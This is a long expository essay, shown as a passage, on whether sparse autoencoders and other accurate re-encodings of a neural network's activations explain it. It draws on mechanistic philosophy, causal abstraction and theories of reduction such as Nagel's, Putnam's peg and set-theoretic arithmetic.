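# Whether a Faithful Re-encoding of a Neural Network Explains It

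## What it means to re-encode a network's computation

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers used in these operations, which are called weights. Anyone with the file of weights can inspect every number in it and repeat every calculation exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat neural networks as a prime example of what goes wrong with reductionism, because researchers know all the parts but still do not understand the whole.

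Since 2023, much of the field's effort has gone into rewriting what happens inside a network in terms people can read. A re-encoding is a rewriting of this kind that lets one recover the original internal states or outputs, exactly or nearly. Re-encodings have become very accurate by some measures, but whether that accuracy amounts to an explanation is a separate question.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

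A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Every layer turns the lists it receives into new lists. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each entry in the list. In GPT-3, a large model from 2020, the main list passed between layers has 12,288 entries.

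The obvious way to read an activation is one entry at a time. In certain layers each entry is a neuron, and one can collect the inputs that drive a neuron to high values and look for what they share. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal case in which each neuron of an image classifier fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Real neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a vision model that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Szegedy and colleagues had already found in 2013 that single neurons in vision models were no easier to interpret than random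 combinations of neurons, as the forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* recounts.

Superposition is the leading hypothesis about why a single neuron often responds to several different properties of the input. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, with some interference between them. The interference stays small as long as few of the properties are present at once. Arabic script, for instance, made up 0.13% of the training tokens for the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied. They found a direction that tracked it closely, but no neuron that did. The neuron most correlated with that direction responded to a mixture of non-English languages.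 Since a passage is seldom in two of those languages at once, sharing a neuron among them causes little interference.

Neurons can become unreadable even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive properties, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one property, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training on prediction favors the mixed neuron even though nothing is in superposition. The superposition hypothesis is also unconfirmed, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider it unclear whether it is fundamentally valid or merely useful.

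### How a sparse autoencoder works

If meaning lies in directions, the task is to find them. Bricken and colleagues wrote an activation x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a fixed offset, each dᵢ is a direction in activation space, and each fᵢ measures how strongly that direction is present in x. The directions together are called the dictionary. In the most closely examined run, x had 512 entries and the dictionary had 4,096 directions. With eight times as many unknown fᵢ as known numbers, the problem has infinitely many solutions. Requiring the fᵢ to be sparse, meaning that nearly all of them are zero for any given x, makes the problem tractable.

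A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns both the dictionary and a quick way of computing the weights. It has two parts. The encoder computes the weights from the activation, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the weights:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

In these formulas n is the number of entries in x and m the number of dictionary entries. E is a table of m rows and n columns, c is a list of m offsets, and ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers by zero. The result f is the list of weights. D is a table of n rows and m columns whose columns are the directions dᵢ, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small on average over a very large sample, 8 billion activations in this case:

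L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in the two lists. The remaining term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by a number λ that the researcher picks. A higher λ leaves fewer entries active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes a loophole in the penalty. Shrinking every weight and lengthening every direction by the same factor leaves x̂ unchanged while the penalty drops towards zero. Researchers close the loophole by fixing each direction at length one or by multiplying each weight in the penalty by the length of its direction. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest weights. The loophole is minor in practice, but it is an early example of two different sets of numbers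 rebuilding the same activation equally well.

Each entry in the learned dictionary is called a dictionary feature. It is part of the re-encoding, and saying that it also corresponds to a working part of the network is a further claim. The loss doesn't depend on what a feature means or on what later layers do with x. A person or a language model labels the feature afterwards, typically by looking at the inputs that activate it. The Arabic-script feature got its label because 81% of the tokens that activated it were in Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues then used later layers as an independent check. When they set the feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens. Among related methods, a transcoder learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input, and a natural language autoencoder uses a passage of text in place of the SAE's list of weights.

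### Reconstruction scores

Two families of score are in common use. One compares activations. The fraction of variance explained is

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − μ‖²)

where μ is the average activation. A re-encoding that returned μ for every input would score 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Many papers report the shortfall from 1 instead, as the fraction of variance unexplained.

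The other family looks at the effect on prediction. Researchers run the network up to the chosen layer, put x̂ in the place of x, let the remaining layers finish, and measure how much the prediction loss rises. To turn the rise into a percentage they compare it with the damage from wiping the layer's activations out altogether:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with x̂) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

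If the original loss were 3.0, the loss with zeros 5.0 and the loss with reconstructions 3.2, the score would be 90%.

The 4,096-entry dictionary of 2023 recovered 79% of the loss by this measure, and a dictionary of 131,072 entries recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advised readers to treat such figures with considerable caution, because zeros are a weak baseline that inflates the percentage, and because they reached similarly high figures by training a new network with a small layer in that position. A reconstruction can look much worse by a different measure. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million entries into GPT-4, and the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

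Variance explained can hide large reconstruction errors. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, traced this problem to a handful of extremely large values that many language models produce at certain positions. Because of these values, a single direction can hold nearly all of the variance in a layer. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, so the overall score can be high even when the SAE reconstructs the other directions poorly. If w is the share of variance along the dominant direction, the true error elsewhere is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported error. Their SAEs for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, so the reported figure understated the error there by a factor of about 890.

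### Three meanings of "faithful"

Papers use the word "faithful" for at least three different achievements, and arguments about explanation go astray when they slide from one to another.

The weakest claim is that a re-encoding restores a state, meaning that x̂ is close to x at one layer. Variance explained measures this closeness. The next claim is behavioural faithfulness, meaning that the outputs agree. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), for example, presents loss recovered as a measure of an SAE's faithfulness to the original model. Restoring the state exactly guarantees the same output, since the remaining layers do the same arithmetic on the same numbers. Restoring it approximately doesn't guarantee this, because even a small error may fall in a direction to which later layers are very sensitive. A large error may do no harm if later layers are insensitive to its direction.

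An account can also match a model in the steps it takes. Two people can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by different methods, one adding them in turn and the other multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result, and both will get 5,050. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "explanatory faithfulness" for agreement in method. They define an account as explanatorily faithful to a model, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives at each layer closely match the model's own. They also ask that its causal structure match the model's at each stage.

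### Two re-encodings that recover everything

A layer with two entries might have the activation h = (3, 4) on some input. Rotating it 90 degrees anticlockwise, which turns any pair (a, b) into (−b, a), gives (−4, 3). Rotating it back gives (3, 4) again. The squared error is zero, the variance explained is 100%, and the prediction loss does not change.

The rest of the network can run directly on the rotated numbers. If the next layer computes twice the first entry plus the second, it gets 2 × 3 + 4 = 10 from the original pair. For the rotated pair, twice the second entry minus the first gives the same result, 2 × 3 − (−4) = 10. We can do this at every layer, as long as we rotate the numbers back before any operation that acts on each entry separately, such as ReLU.

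Rotating by any other angle also gives a perfect score, as does any rotation in 512 dimensions. But perfect recovery is not enough to make an account explanatory. If it were, every one of these infinitely many rotations would explain the network, including the rotation by zero degrees, which returns the original list of numbers that needed explaining because it was unreadable.

Rotation also passes the stricter tests. A network rewritten this way goes through the same stages as the original, and its intermediate activations match the original's exactly once they are rotated back. It therefore satisfies the definition of explanatory faithfulness as well as anything could, but so does an unaltered copy of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be understandable to people as well as faithful, and they remark that a zip file does not obviously give more understanding than the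 data packed into it.

The SAE loss also has a sparsity term, which can differ between rotations. The absolute values of the entries in (3, 4) sum to 7, as they do after a 90-degree counterclockwise rotation to (−4, 3). Rotating (3, 4) clockwise by about 53 degrees instead gives (5, 0), which has a sum of 5 and only one active entry. A low sum for one activation is uninformative, because any single vector can be rotated onto an axis. But keeping the total low across billions of activations requires directions along which many of them lie, so the sparsity term constrains the encoding according to how the activations are distributed.

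A re-encoding can be accurate and sparse without explaining the network. For example, a lookup table could have one row for each input in a data set, containing the activation the network produced for that input. It would recover every activation in that data set perfectly, and it would be as sparse as possible because each input uses only one row. Sparse autoencoders can become more like this table as their dictionaries grow larger and sparser. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the limit is one entry per data point, which they judge clearly less interpretable.

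Matching a network's outputs is not enough to re-encode its computation, even if the table has a row for every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table of all ten-token inputs would need about 10⁴⁷ rows. If each row recorded the network's prediction, the table would never be wrong, but it would contain only the input-prediction pairs that running the network had already supplied. It would not show how the network gets from the tokens to the prediction.

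These cases do not make accuracy unnecessary, since an account that gets a network's states badly wrong is hardly an account of that network. But the people who developed SAEs did not rely on reconstruction alone. Bricken and colleagues also wanted to interpret what activates each feature and what effects it has, and they listed the share of the layer's function that the features cover as a further requirement. The reconstruction score should not be used as a substitute for these other requirements, and the risk of doing so is not limited to toy examples. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that several kinds of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance in artificial data but found almost none of the features that generated it.

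### What there is to explain

An explanation answers a question, so a request to explain a network must specify the explanandum, the thing to be explained. This can be a single output. Sharkey and colleagues associate an earlier thread of interpretability research with the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" The explanandum can also be an ability that generalises to inputs absent from training, which both Sharkey and colleagues and Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat as the target of mechanistic interpretability. Or it can be how training produced the ability.

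Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and turned out to use a method based on Fourier transforms, which decompose signals into waves. One could try to explain why this network outputs 2 for 7 + 7 on a twelve-hour clock, how it adds pairs of numbers that were not in its training data, why training led to waves rather than a memorised table, or any pattern in its errors. A list of the dictionary features active on 7 + 7 might begin to explain that one output, but explaining the general ability requires something that holds across all the pairs. The question about training requires evidence from training, because even an exact re-encoding of the finished network doesn't record how its weights came about.

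How precise the account must be also depends on its purpose. A guarantee about a safety-critical system requires closer agreement between the account and the network than a rough attempt at steering does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that choosing how to measure precision is a judgement about what matters.

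These distinctions let us state the question fairly exactly: if a re-encoding restores a network's states or outputs on a given range of inputs to within a small error, does it explain a given explanandum, and if not, what must be added? Bricken and colleagues asked a version of this in 2023, whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but did not take a side. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) still lists among the open problems what a decomposition is, what a feature is and what makes a mechanistic explanation good. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) adds that approaches in the field have different objects of explanation, and that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity.

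Four views differ on when a re-encoding explains a network's behaviour. On the causal-mechanical view, it does so when its parts and their interactions correspond to the causal steps by which the network produces that behaviour. On the reduction view, even a flawless translation into other terms may not explain the behaviour, because deriving one description from another differs from knowing why something happens. Unificationists think an account explains to the extent that it covers many cases with few principles, and some researchers measure this by the number of bits needed to state the account. Others regard feature dictionaries as technical tools that help researchers find and test explanations but are not themselves explanations.

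## The view that a decomposition explains when it matches the network's causal steps

Philosophers who favour causal explanation start from cases where people can predict something well without explaining it. *When mechanistic models explain* (Craver 2006) gives the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which set the planets on circles that moved along other circles. Astronomers could use it to predict where a planet would appear, but nobody now thinks those circles explain why planets move. Similarly, a slide rule uses logarithmic scales to get the same products as a person multiplying, although most people don't multiply that way. In both cases the inputs and outputs match but the parts don't, and a re-encoding with an excellent reconstruction score may have the same fault. On the mechanistic view, it explains the network only if its parts correspond to the network's working parts.

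### Parts, activities and organisation

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of its examples is a nerve cell signalling to its neighbour. The cell releases molecules, which drift across a gap, bind to receptors on the next cell and change its electrical state. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are the activities. The organisation also matters, because the molecules would not arrive if the cells were too far apart. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) similarly define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and how both are organised.

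None of this is meant as a strict test. Mechanists have mostly avoided giving necessary and sufficient conditions and have tried to describe how scientists use the word "mechanism", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*. Machamer and colleagues limited their analysis to molecular biology and neurobiology and left open whether it holds elsewhere.

They do insist on activities as well as entities. They write that pneumonia disappears because of what penicillin does, so naming the drug is not enough. If a mechanism runs A → B → C, each arrow must stand for an activity that someone can specify, and a missing arrow leaves a gap in the explanation. This is a reason not to treat a feature dictionary as a complete explanation. A sparse autoencoder trained on one layer lists candidate entities, the features active on a given input, but it does not describe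 the activities by which features at one layer produce features at the next.

Craver also warns that what he calls filler terms, such as "encode", "process" and "represent", can stand in for an activity that nobody has worked out. They are harmless as placeholders, but a researcher who forgets that they are placeholders has only an illusion of understanding. Interpretability researchers rely heavily on these words. Saying that a feature represents Arabic script gives it a role, but a mechanist would also ask which earlier computations raise its value and which later ones depend on it.

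### The mapping requirement and Woodward's test

Many mathematical models in neuroscience fit their data closely without describing any neural machinery. Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that such models merely redescribe a phenomenon. To explain it, a model's variables must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism responsible, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among those components. For a neural network, this would mean that each dictionary feature corresponds to something the network computes with, and that each influence between features in the account matches an influence inside the network.

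In *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, Ross describes significant resistance to the mapping requirement within dynamical systems neuroscience, where some hold that a mathematical model can explain without referring to underlying mechanisms. If they are right, a re-encoding that failed the requirement might still explain the network in some other way.

Craver defends the distinction by pointing to what explanations let people do. He draws on James Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, which ties explanation to intervention. Someone who has an explanation of a system can say how it behaves and how it would behave if some part of it were changed. Woodward calls questions about such changes what-if-things-had-been-different questions, and deeper explanations let people answer more of them. A summary of past behaviour lets people answer a few, but it doesn't specify the conditions under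 which the pattern would break down.

Craver illustrates the difference with Daniel Povinelli's experiments in which chimpanzees had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. Povinelli put a small trap in the floor of the tube, and three of the seven animals learned to insert the stick at the end furthest from the peanut. They kept doing this after he turned the tube over, although the trap was now on top and could catch nothing. They seem to have learned a rule that worked without understanding what the trap did.

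Woodward's test is easy to run on a neural network, though often hard on a living brain. A researcher can set any internal value to any number, rerun the network and repeat the experiment exactly. This makes networks unusually good subjects for the mechanistic view, since every claim about a part implies a prediction about what would happen if that part changed, and researchers can check it.

### The case for seeking mechanisms in trained networks

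In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. They contrast this with the usual practice in explainable AI of picking a separate technique for each situation. One such technique, LIME, fits a simple linear model to highlight which properties of an input mattered most for one classification. This can help a user judge a classifier, but it doesn't show how the system works as a whole or how it will behave in new circumstances.

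Their example of what gets missed is CLIP, a model trained to match images with the text that accompanied them online. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had given no reason to expect this. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the image would not have explained why CLIP relied on the word and ignored the fruit. When researchers looked inside the model, they found neurons that responded to both pictures and written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

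Kästner and Crook take three activities from the life sciences, drawing on work by Bechtel and his collaborators. In decomposition, researchers break an ability down into simpler functions. In localisation, they assign each function to a part of the system. In recomposition, they rebuild the system from its parts to see whether the account works. All three appear in Kästner and Crook's main case, Chris Olah and colleagues' study of how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves.

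Olah's team first generated images that strongly activated each neuron and sorted the neurons in the early layers into families, such as line detectors and curve detectors. They then followed the connection weights backwards from the curve detectors to the input. The circuit they found spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but it can be described in a few sentences. Simple edge filters combine into short line fragments, which combine into lines and rough curves, which in turn combine into curve detectors. Tests with artificial images counted against the rival hypothesis that the neurons recognised a limited set of curved objects, because the neurons kept responding to curves when the fill and colour changed. Finally, one of the researchers followed the description to set the weights of a new circuit by hand, and its responses closely resembled those of the original.

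Kästner and Crook regard the hand-built circuit as a severe test, one that the hypothesis would very probably have failed if it were false. By themselves, the similar responses show only that the described method is enough to detect curves in this way. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses the same method comes from the structure that Olah's team read from its original weights. Together, the responses and the weights come close to meeting Kaplan and Craver's requirement. But curve detection is one ability in the early layers of an image classifier, and most of the circuit's parts were individual neurons with readable roles. In language models, where superposition makes many neurons hard to read, researchers have to find the parts before they can trace the connections.

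Kästner and Crook argue that large networks can be decomposable to different degrees, that their parts may be distributed over many neurons, and that only a serious attempt will show how far a given network can be taken apart. They answer the objection that nobody could inspect GPT-3's 175 billion parameters by pointing out that patterns recur, as in families of curve detectors that differ only in orientation. They concede that decades of neuroscience have not produced a full account of the brain, but note that a network's weights, training data and internal states can all be inspected. These are good reasons to look for mechanisms, but they do not show that a large language model's mechanisms will be simple enough to describe.

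### Explanations already inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi more boldly claim that trained networks already contain explanations, which researchers can extract. They use "ur-explanation", from the German prefix meaning "original", for the idealised explanation of a model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. On this view, the task of mechanistic interpretability is to find an account that matches the ur-explanation, rather than a plausible story that happens to fit the outputs.

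Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this with a version of the no-miracles argument, which philosophers use to defend belief in electrons and other unobservable things. The original argument holds that a theory's successful new predictions would be a miracle if the theory were badly wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's success on new data would likewise be a miracle if its internal representations did not correspond, at least roughly, to things in the world. They extend the argument to researchers' accounts of networks. If an account predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations behave as representations when researchers intervene on them, it would be a strange coincidence for the account to be far from the ur-explanation.

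The argument gives some reason to expect that networks which generalise contain structure worth finding, but it is a weaker guide to what that structure is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a model may memorise some answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb, and such a model can still predict well on familiar kinds of input. Success at predicting activations also does not favour one account over another when several succeed equally, as the rotated networks do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the ur-explanation is unique, but this is disputed.

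Their definition of mechanistic interpretability sets four conditions on an explanation:

- **Model-level.** It concerns the network itself, which turns an input into a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software, which may choose among the tokens, call tools or combine several models, needs an explanation of its own.
- **Ontic.** It refers to real entities. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but fails this condition because there is no aether.
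- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows the process from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to real atoms but describes no such process.
- **Falsifiable.** Some possible observation would count against it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list this condition without developing it.

They measure an account's explanatory faithfulness by how closely it matches the network's activations at each layer. They suggest that the Fourier-based account of the modular-addition network might qualify. Other published accounts match less closely, and a network's performance drops noticeably when researchers replace the computation with one of these accounts of it.

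### What an exact copy lacks

A lookup table could list the activations at every layer for every input. Its entries would match the network's activations perfectly, but they wouldn't produce one another, so changing an entry for layer 3 would leave the entry for layer 4 unchanged. The table fails Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition only because they also require an account to match the network's causal structure at each stage.

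An exact copy of the network is harder to exclude, because its causal structure matches too. It also meets the four conditions: it concerns the model, its numbers are the real ones, its causal chain has no gaps, and a single wrong output would refute it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss a similar case, a complete record of the arithmetic that a network performs on one input. They call this record the "straightforward explanation" and observe that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives its output for that input. Such a record is always available, but they don't consider it a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

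Their objection therefore has to come from outside the definition of faithfulness, and they base it on compression and human understanding. A table of an ideal pendulum's positions would be long, but an equation and a starting position are enough to regenerate and extend it. On their account, someone who understands a set of observations has a shorter description that can regenerate and extend them. A copy of a network is no shorter than the network. The description of the curve circuit is far shorter than a list of 50,000 parameters, and the hand-built version shows that the description keeps enough detail to work.

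However, an account that leaves out details will no longer match every activation exactly, so someone has to decide how close a match is enough. Craver faces the same difficulty in biology, where he expects that an ideally complete description of a mechanism would be "utterly unilluminating" to human beings. His solution is to keep only the details relevant to the phenomenon being explained. The choice of phenomenon depends on the context, but once it is made, whether a given detail makes a difference to that phenomenon is a matter of fact. A mechanist can therefore discard most of the network's arithmetic without choosing arbitrarily what to keep.

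Faithfulness is a relation between an account and a network, but human understanding also depends on the concepts a reader has or could learn, which no comparison of activations can measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network might compute with "alien concepts" that no person could grasp. They hope that few such concepts matter, but they present this as a conjecture and offer no argument for it. If they are wrong, a compact and faithful account of a network could explain nothing to anyone. Kästner and Crook are more confident, because scientists have often invented new concepts when existing ones were inadequate.

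### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal way to say that a short account of a network has the right causal structure, even though it has far too few variables to match every number in the network. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes causal abstraction as the theory that a coarser causal model can be a faithful simplification of the true one.

To set it up, a researcher pairs each variable V in the simple model with a part of the network, such as a group of neurons or a direction in activation space. The pairing includes a rule τ that translates the state of that part into a value of V. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if the following holds for every permitted state p of the part:

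network's output with the part set to p = simple model's output with V set to τ(p)

The network's outputs also need translating if they are in a different form from the simple model's. Researchers usually choose p by running the network on a second input and recording the state that the part takes. The input whose processing they alter is called the base input, and the one that provides the recorded state is called the source input.

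Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes that it computes (a + b) + c. The researcher pairs the account's one intermediate variable, a + b, with a hidden unit u. To test the account, the researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but overwrites u with the value it had on a source input, (4, 5, 6). Since a + b is 9 on the source input and c is 3 on the base input, the network must output 9 + 3 = 12 for the account to pass.

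Without the intervention, the network would output 6 for the base input and 15 for the source input, so it would not output 12 for either. If the intervention instead produced 6, that would suggest that the later computation ignores u, while 15 would suggest that u already holds the sum of all three numbers.

Suppose that the network really computes a + (b + c) and stores b + c in u. Its ordinary outputs still match the account's for every input, so no test of behavioural faithfulness could reveal the mistake. The intervention above would not reveal it either. On the source input u is 5 + 6 = 11, and adding the base input's a gives 11 + 1 = 12, as the account predicts. The two results coincide whenever c − a is the same in both inputs, as it is here. With (4, 5, 7) as the source input, the account still predicts 9 + 3 = 12, but the network gives 12 + 1 = 13. A single successful intervention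 is therefore weak evidence. The definition requires agreement on all permitted interventions, which experimenters approximate by testing many pairs of inputs and reporting how often the network's output matches the prediction.

An exact copy passes too, with every number paired with itself. But the account with one intermediate variable can also pass, even if the network spreads a + b over a thousand neurons, as long as τ can compute the sum from them. Under causal abstraction, then, an account can leave out detail and still give correct answers to Woodward's what-if questions at its own level. However, if there is no limit on how complex τ can be, even a bad account can pass trivially.

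### When a dictionary describes a mechanism

A sparse autoencoder's encoder can serve as τ because it translates an activation into values for a list of named variables. The mechanistic question is whether the network uses those variables. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activation represents some property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property. The network must use that information, so that removing it harms performance on tasks that depend on it. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent, so that inserting it while the network processes another input makes the network more likely to treat that input as having the property.

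The Arabic-script feature does well on the first two criteria, given what Bricken and colleagues found. One could test for misrepresentation by inserting the feature while the model reads English and checking whether Arabic continuations become more likely. A feature that reconstructs part of the activation but has no effect under such interventions would improve the reconstruction score without being part of the mechanism.

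Even if every feature in a dictionary plays a causal role in the network, an explanation must also show how the features affect one another. Saphra and Wiegreffe make a similar point about induction heads, components that help a language model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding what followed "A" earlier. Some researchers reserve the word "mechanistic" for explanations that trace the complete causal path from input to output. By that standard, induction heads are only one step, and an explanation must also cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns what the heads retrieve into a prediction. Circuit tracing attempts to fill in the path for dictionary features by showing how features in one layer raise or lower those in the next.

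Reconstruction error matters here because it leaves the causal account incomplete. The part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct still passes to later layers of the network and may affect the output.

A feature's label needs its own evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* separates the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that causes the network's behavior, from its content, the thing it is about. A dictionary direction is a candidate vehicle, and its label is a guess about content. If researchers label a direction "Arabic" when it tracks right-to-left scripts in general, the direction may still be part of the mechanism, but predictions based on the label will be wrong about what the network does with Hebrew.

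## The view that translation into other terms need not explain

In philosophy, reducing one theory to another means deriving the first theory's claims from the second's, usually after translating them into the second's terms. Some reductions are among the best explanations in science, but others, according to several philosophers, preserve every truth of a theory without explaining any of them. If they are right, a re-encoding of a neural network could be perfectly accurate without explaining why the network behaves as it does.

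### Nagel's model

In 1961, Ernest Nagel gave the classic account of reduction, in which one theory is reduced to another by deriving its laws from the other's laws. The reduced theory often uses terms that the reducing theory lacks. Mechanics, for example, has terms for mass, position and velocity but none for temperature. The derivation therefore needs bridge principles, which link the missing terms to terms of the reducing theory.

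The usual illustration is the law for a thin gas, PV = NkT. P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature above absolute zero and k a fixed constant. Suppose that the molecules, each of mass m, fly about in a cubic box with sides of length L. A molecule approaching one wall at speed u strikes it every 2L/u seconds. Each bounce reverses its motion and transfers momentum 2mu to the wall, so the average force is 2mu ÷ (2L/u) = mu²/L. Adding the forces from all the molecules and dividing by the wall's area, L², gives the pressure. Since the molecules move equally in all three dimensions, the average of u² is a third of the average of v², where v is a molecule's full speed. The result is

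PV = ⅔ N × (average of ½mv²)

The equation does not yet include temperature. The bridge principle introduces it by equating a molecule's average kinetic energy, the average of ½mv², with (3/2)kT. Substituting (3/2)kT for the average kinetic energy gives PV = NkT.

Few people doubt that this derivation explains something. It shows that heating a sealed container raises the pressure because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. The derivation ignores the space that molecules take up and the forces between them, so it also shows when to expect the law to fail.

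Nagel made explanation part of the definition of reduction. D'Alessandro (2017), in *Arithmetic, Set Theory, Reduction and Explanation*, suspects that Nagel did so because he thought deducing something from laws explained it, a view that nearly everyone has since abandoned. D'Alessandro prefers a looser definition, on which one theory reduces to another if its theorems can be translated into theorems of the other. This definition leaves open whether the translation explains anything.

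Crowther (2025), in *Another 100 Years of Quantum Interpretation?*, stays closer to Nagel, treating reduction as derivation, but holds that it explains even when a theory reduces to its own successor. Newtonian mechanics follows approximately from special relativity at low speeds, and this explains why the older theory worked so well. Thomas Nickles had denied in 1973 that such reductions explain. Even if Crowther is right, the argument concerns cases where the reducing theory is more accurate than the theory it reduces, or covers more phenomena. A sparse dictionary covers the same activations as the network, slightly less accurately, so the argument gives no reason to think that the dictionary explains the network.

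### Pegs and money

Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that one can deduce a fact from physics without explaining it. He imagined a board with a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter, and a square peg slightly less than an inch wide. The peg goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, someone could list the position and velocity of every particle in the peg and the board, and calculate that no path takes the peg through the round hole. Putnam thought this calculation was either no explanation or a terrible one.

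A better explanation is that the peg and the board are rigid and that the peg measures about 1.3 inches from corner to corner. This explanation holds for any rigid material, whereas someone with the particle calculation for a wooden peg would have to start again for a steel one. The calculation does contain the relevant fact, because the particles' positions fix the width of the peg, but it also contains a vast number of irrelevant facts and doesn't show which ones matter.

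Jerry Fodor's 1974 argument about bridge principles used the example of Gresham's law, that bad money drives good money out of circulation. Money can consist of coins, banknotes, shells or entries in a bank's records. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. A bridge principle linking "money" to physics would have to list all these things, and whatever else people might use, joined by "or". Fodor accepted that every payment is a physical event, but he doubted that such a mixed list corresponds to anything in the laws of physics. Unless it does, Gresham's law doesn't reduce to physics in Nagel's sense.

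Networks, too, can implement the same method in many ways. Suppose that two networks do clock arithmetic by the same Fourier-based method but have different weights because their training started from different random numbers. A weight-by-weight account would make them look like two unrelated calculations. One needs a description of their shared method to explain why both can add pairs of numbers that were not in their training data.

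### Arithmetic rewritten in sets

The peg and gas examples each pair a familiar object with a far more detailed account of it. A re-encoding instead replaces one detailed account with another. The closest parallel is from the early twentieth century, when mathematicians found ways to rewrite arithmetic entirely in terms of sets, which are collections of objects.

The two best-known ways of defining the natural numbers as sets both use the empty set, ∅, as 0. In John von Neumann's system, the number after n is n ∪ {n}, the set containing n and every member of n. In Ernst Zermelo's, it is {n}, the set whose only member is n.

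| Number | Von Neumann | Zermelo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | ∅ |
| 1 | {∅} | {∅} |
| 2 | {∅, {∅}} | {{∅}} |
| 3 | {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} | {{{∅}}} |

Both systems support all of arithmetic. If S(n) is the number after n, two rules define addition: m + 0 = m, and m + S(n) = S(m + n). They give 2 + 1 = S(2 + 0) = S(2). In von Neumann's system, 2 is {∅, {∅}}, and S(2) is {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}}, his 3. In Zermelo's system, 2 is {{∅}}, and S(2) is {{{∅}}}, his 3. Multiplication has similar rules, m × 0 = 0 and m × S(n) = (m × n) + m, and m is less than n if adding some number other than 0 to m gives n.

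This works for every arithmetical truth. If the table is continued without end, its rows pair each number in one system with a number in the other. The pairing matches 0 with 0, and whenever it matches two numbers it also matches their successors. Since addition, multiplication and order depend only on 0 and S, any statement of arithmetic is true in one system exactly when it is true in the other. The systems differ only in matters outside arithmetic, such as which members a number has. Von Neumann's 3 has three members, including 1, whereas the only member of Zermelo's 3 is 2.

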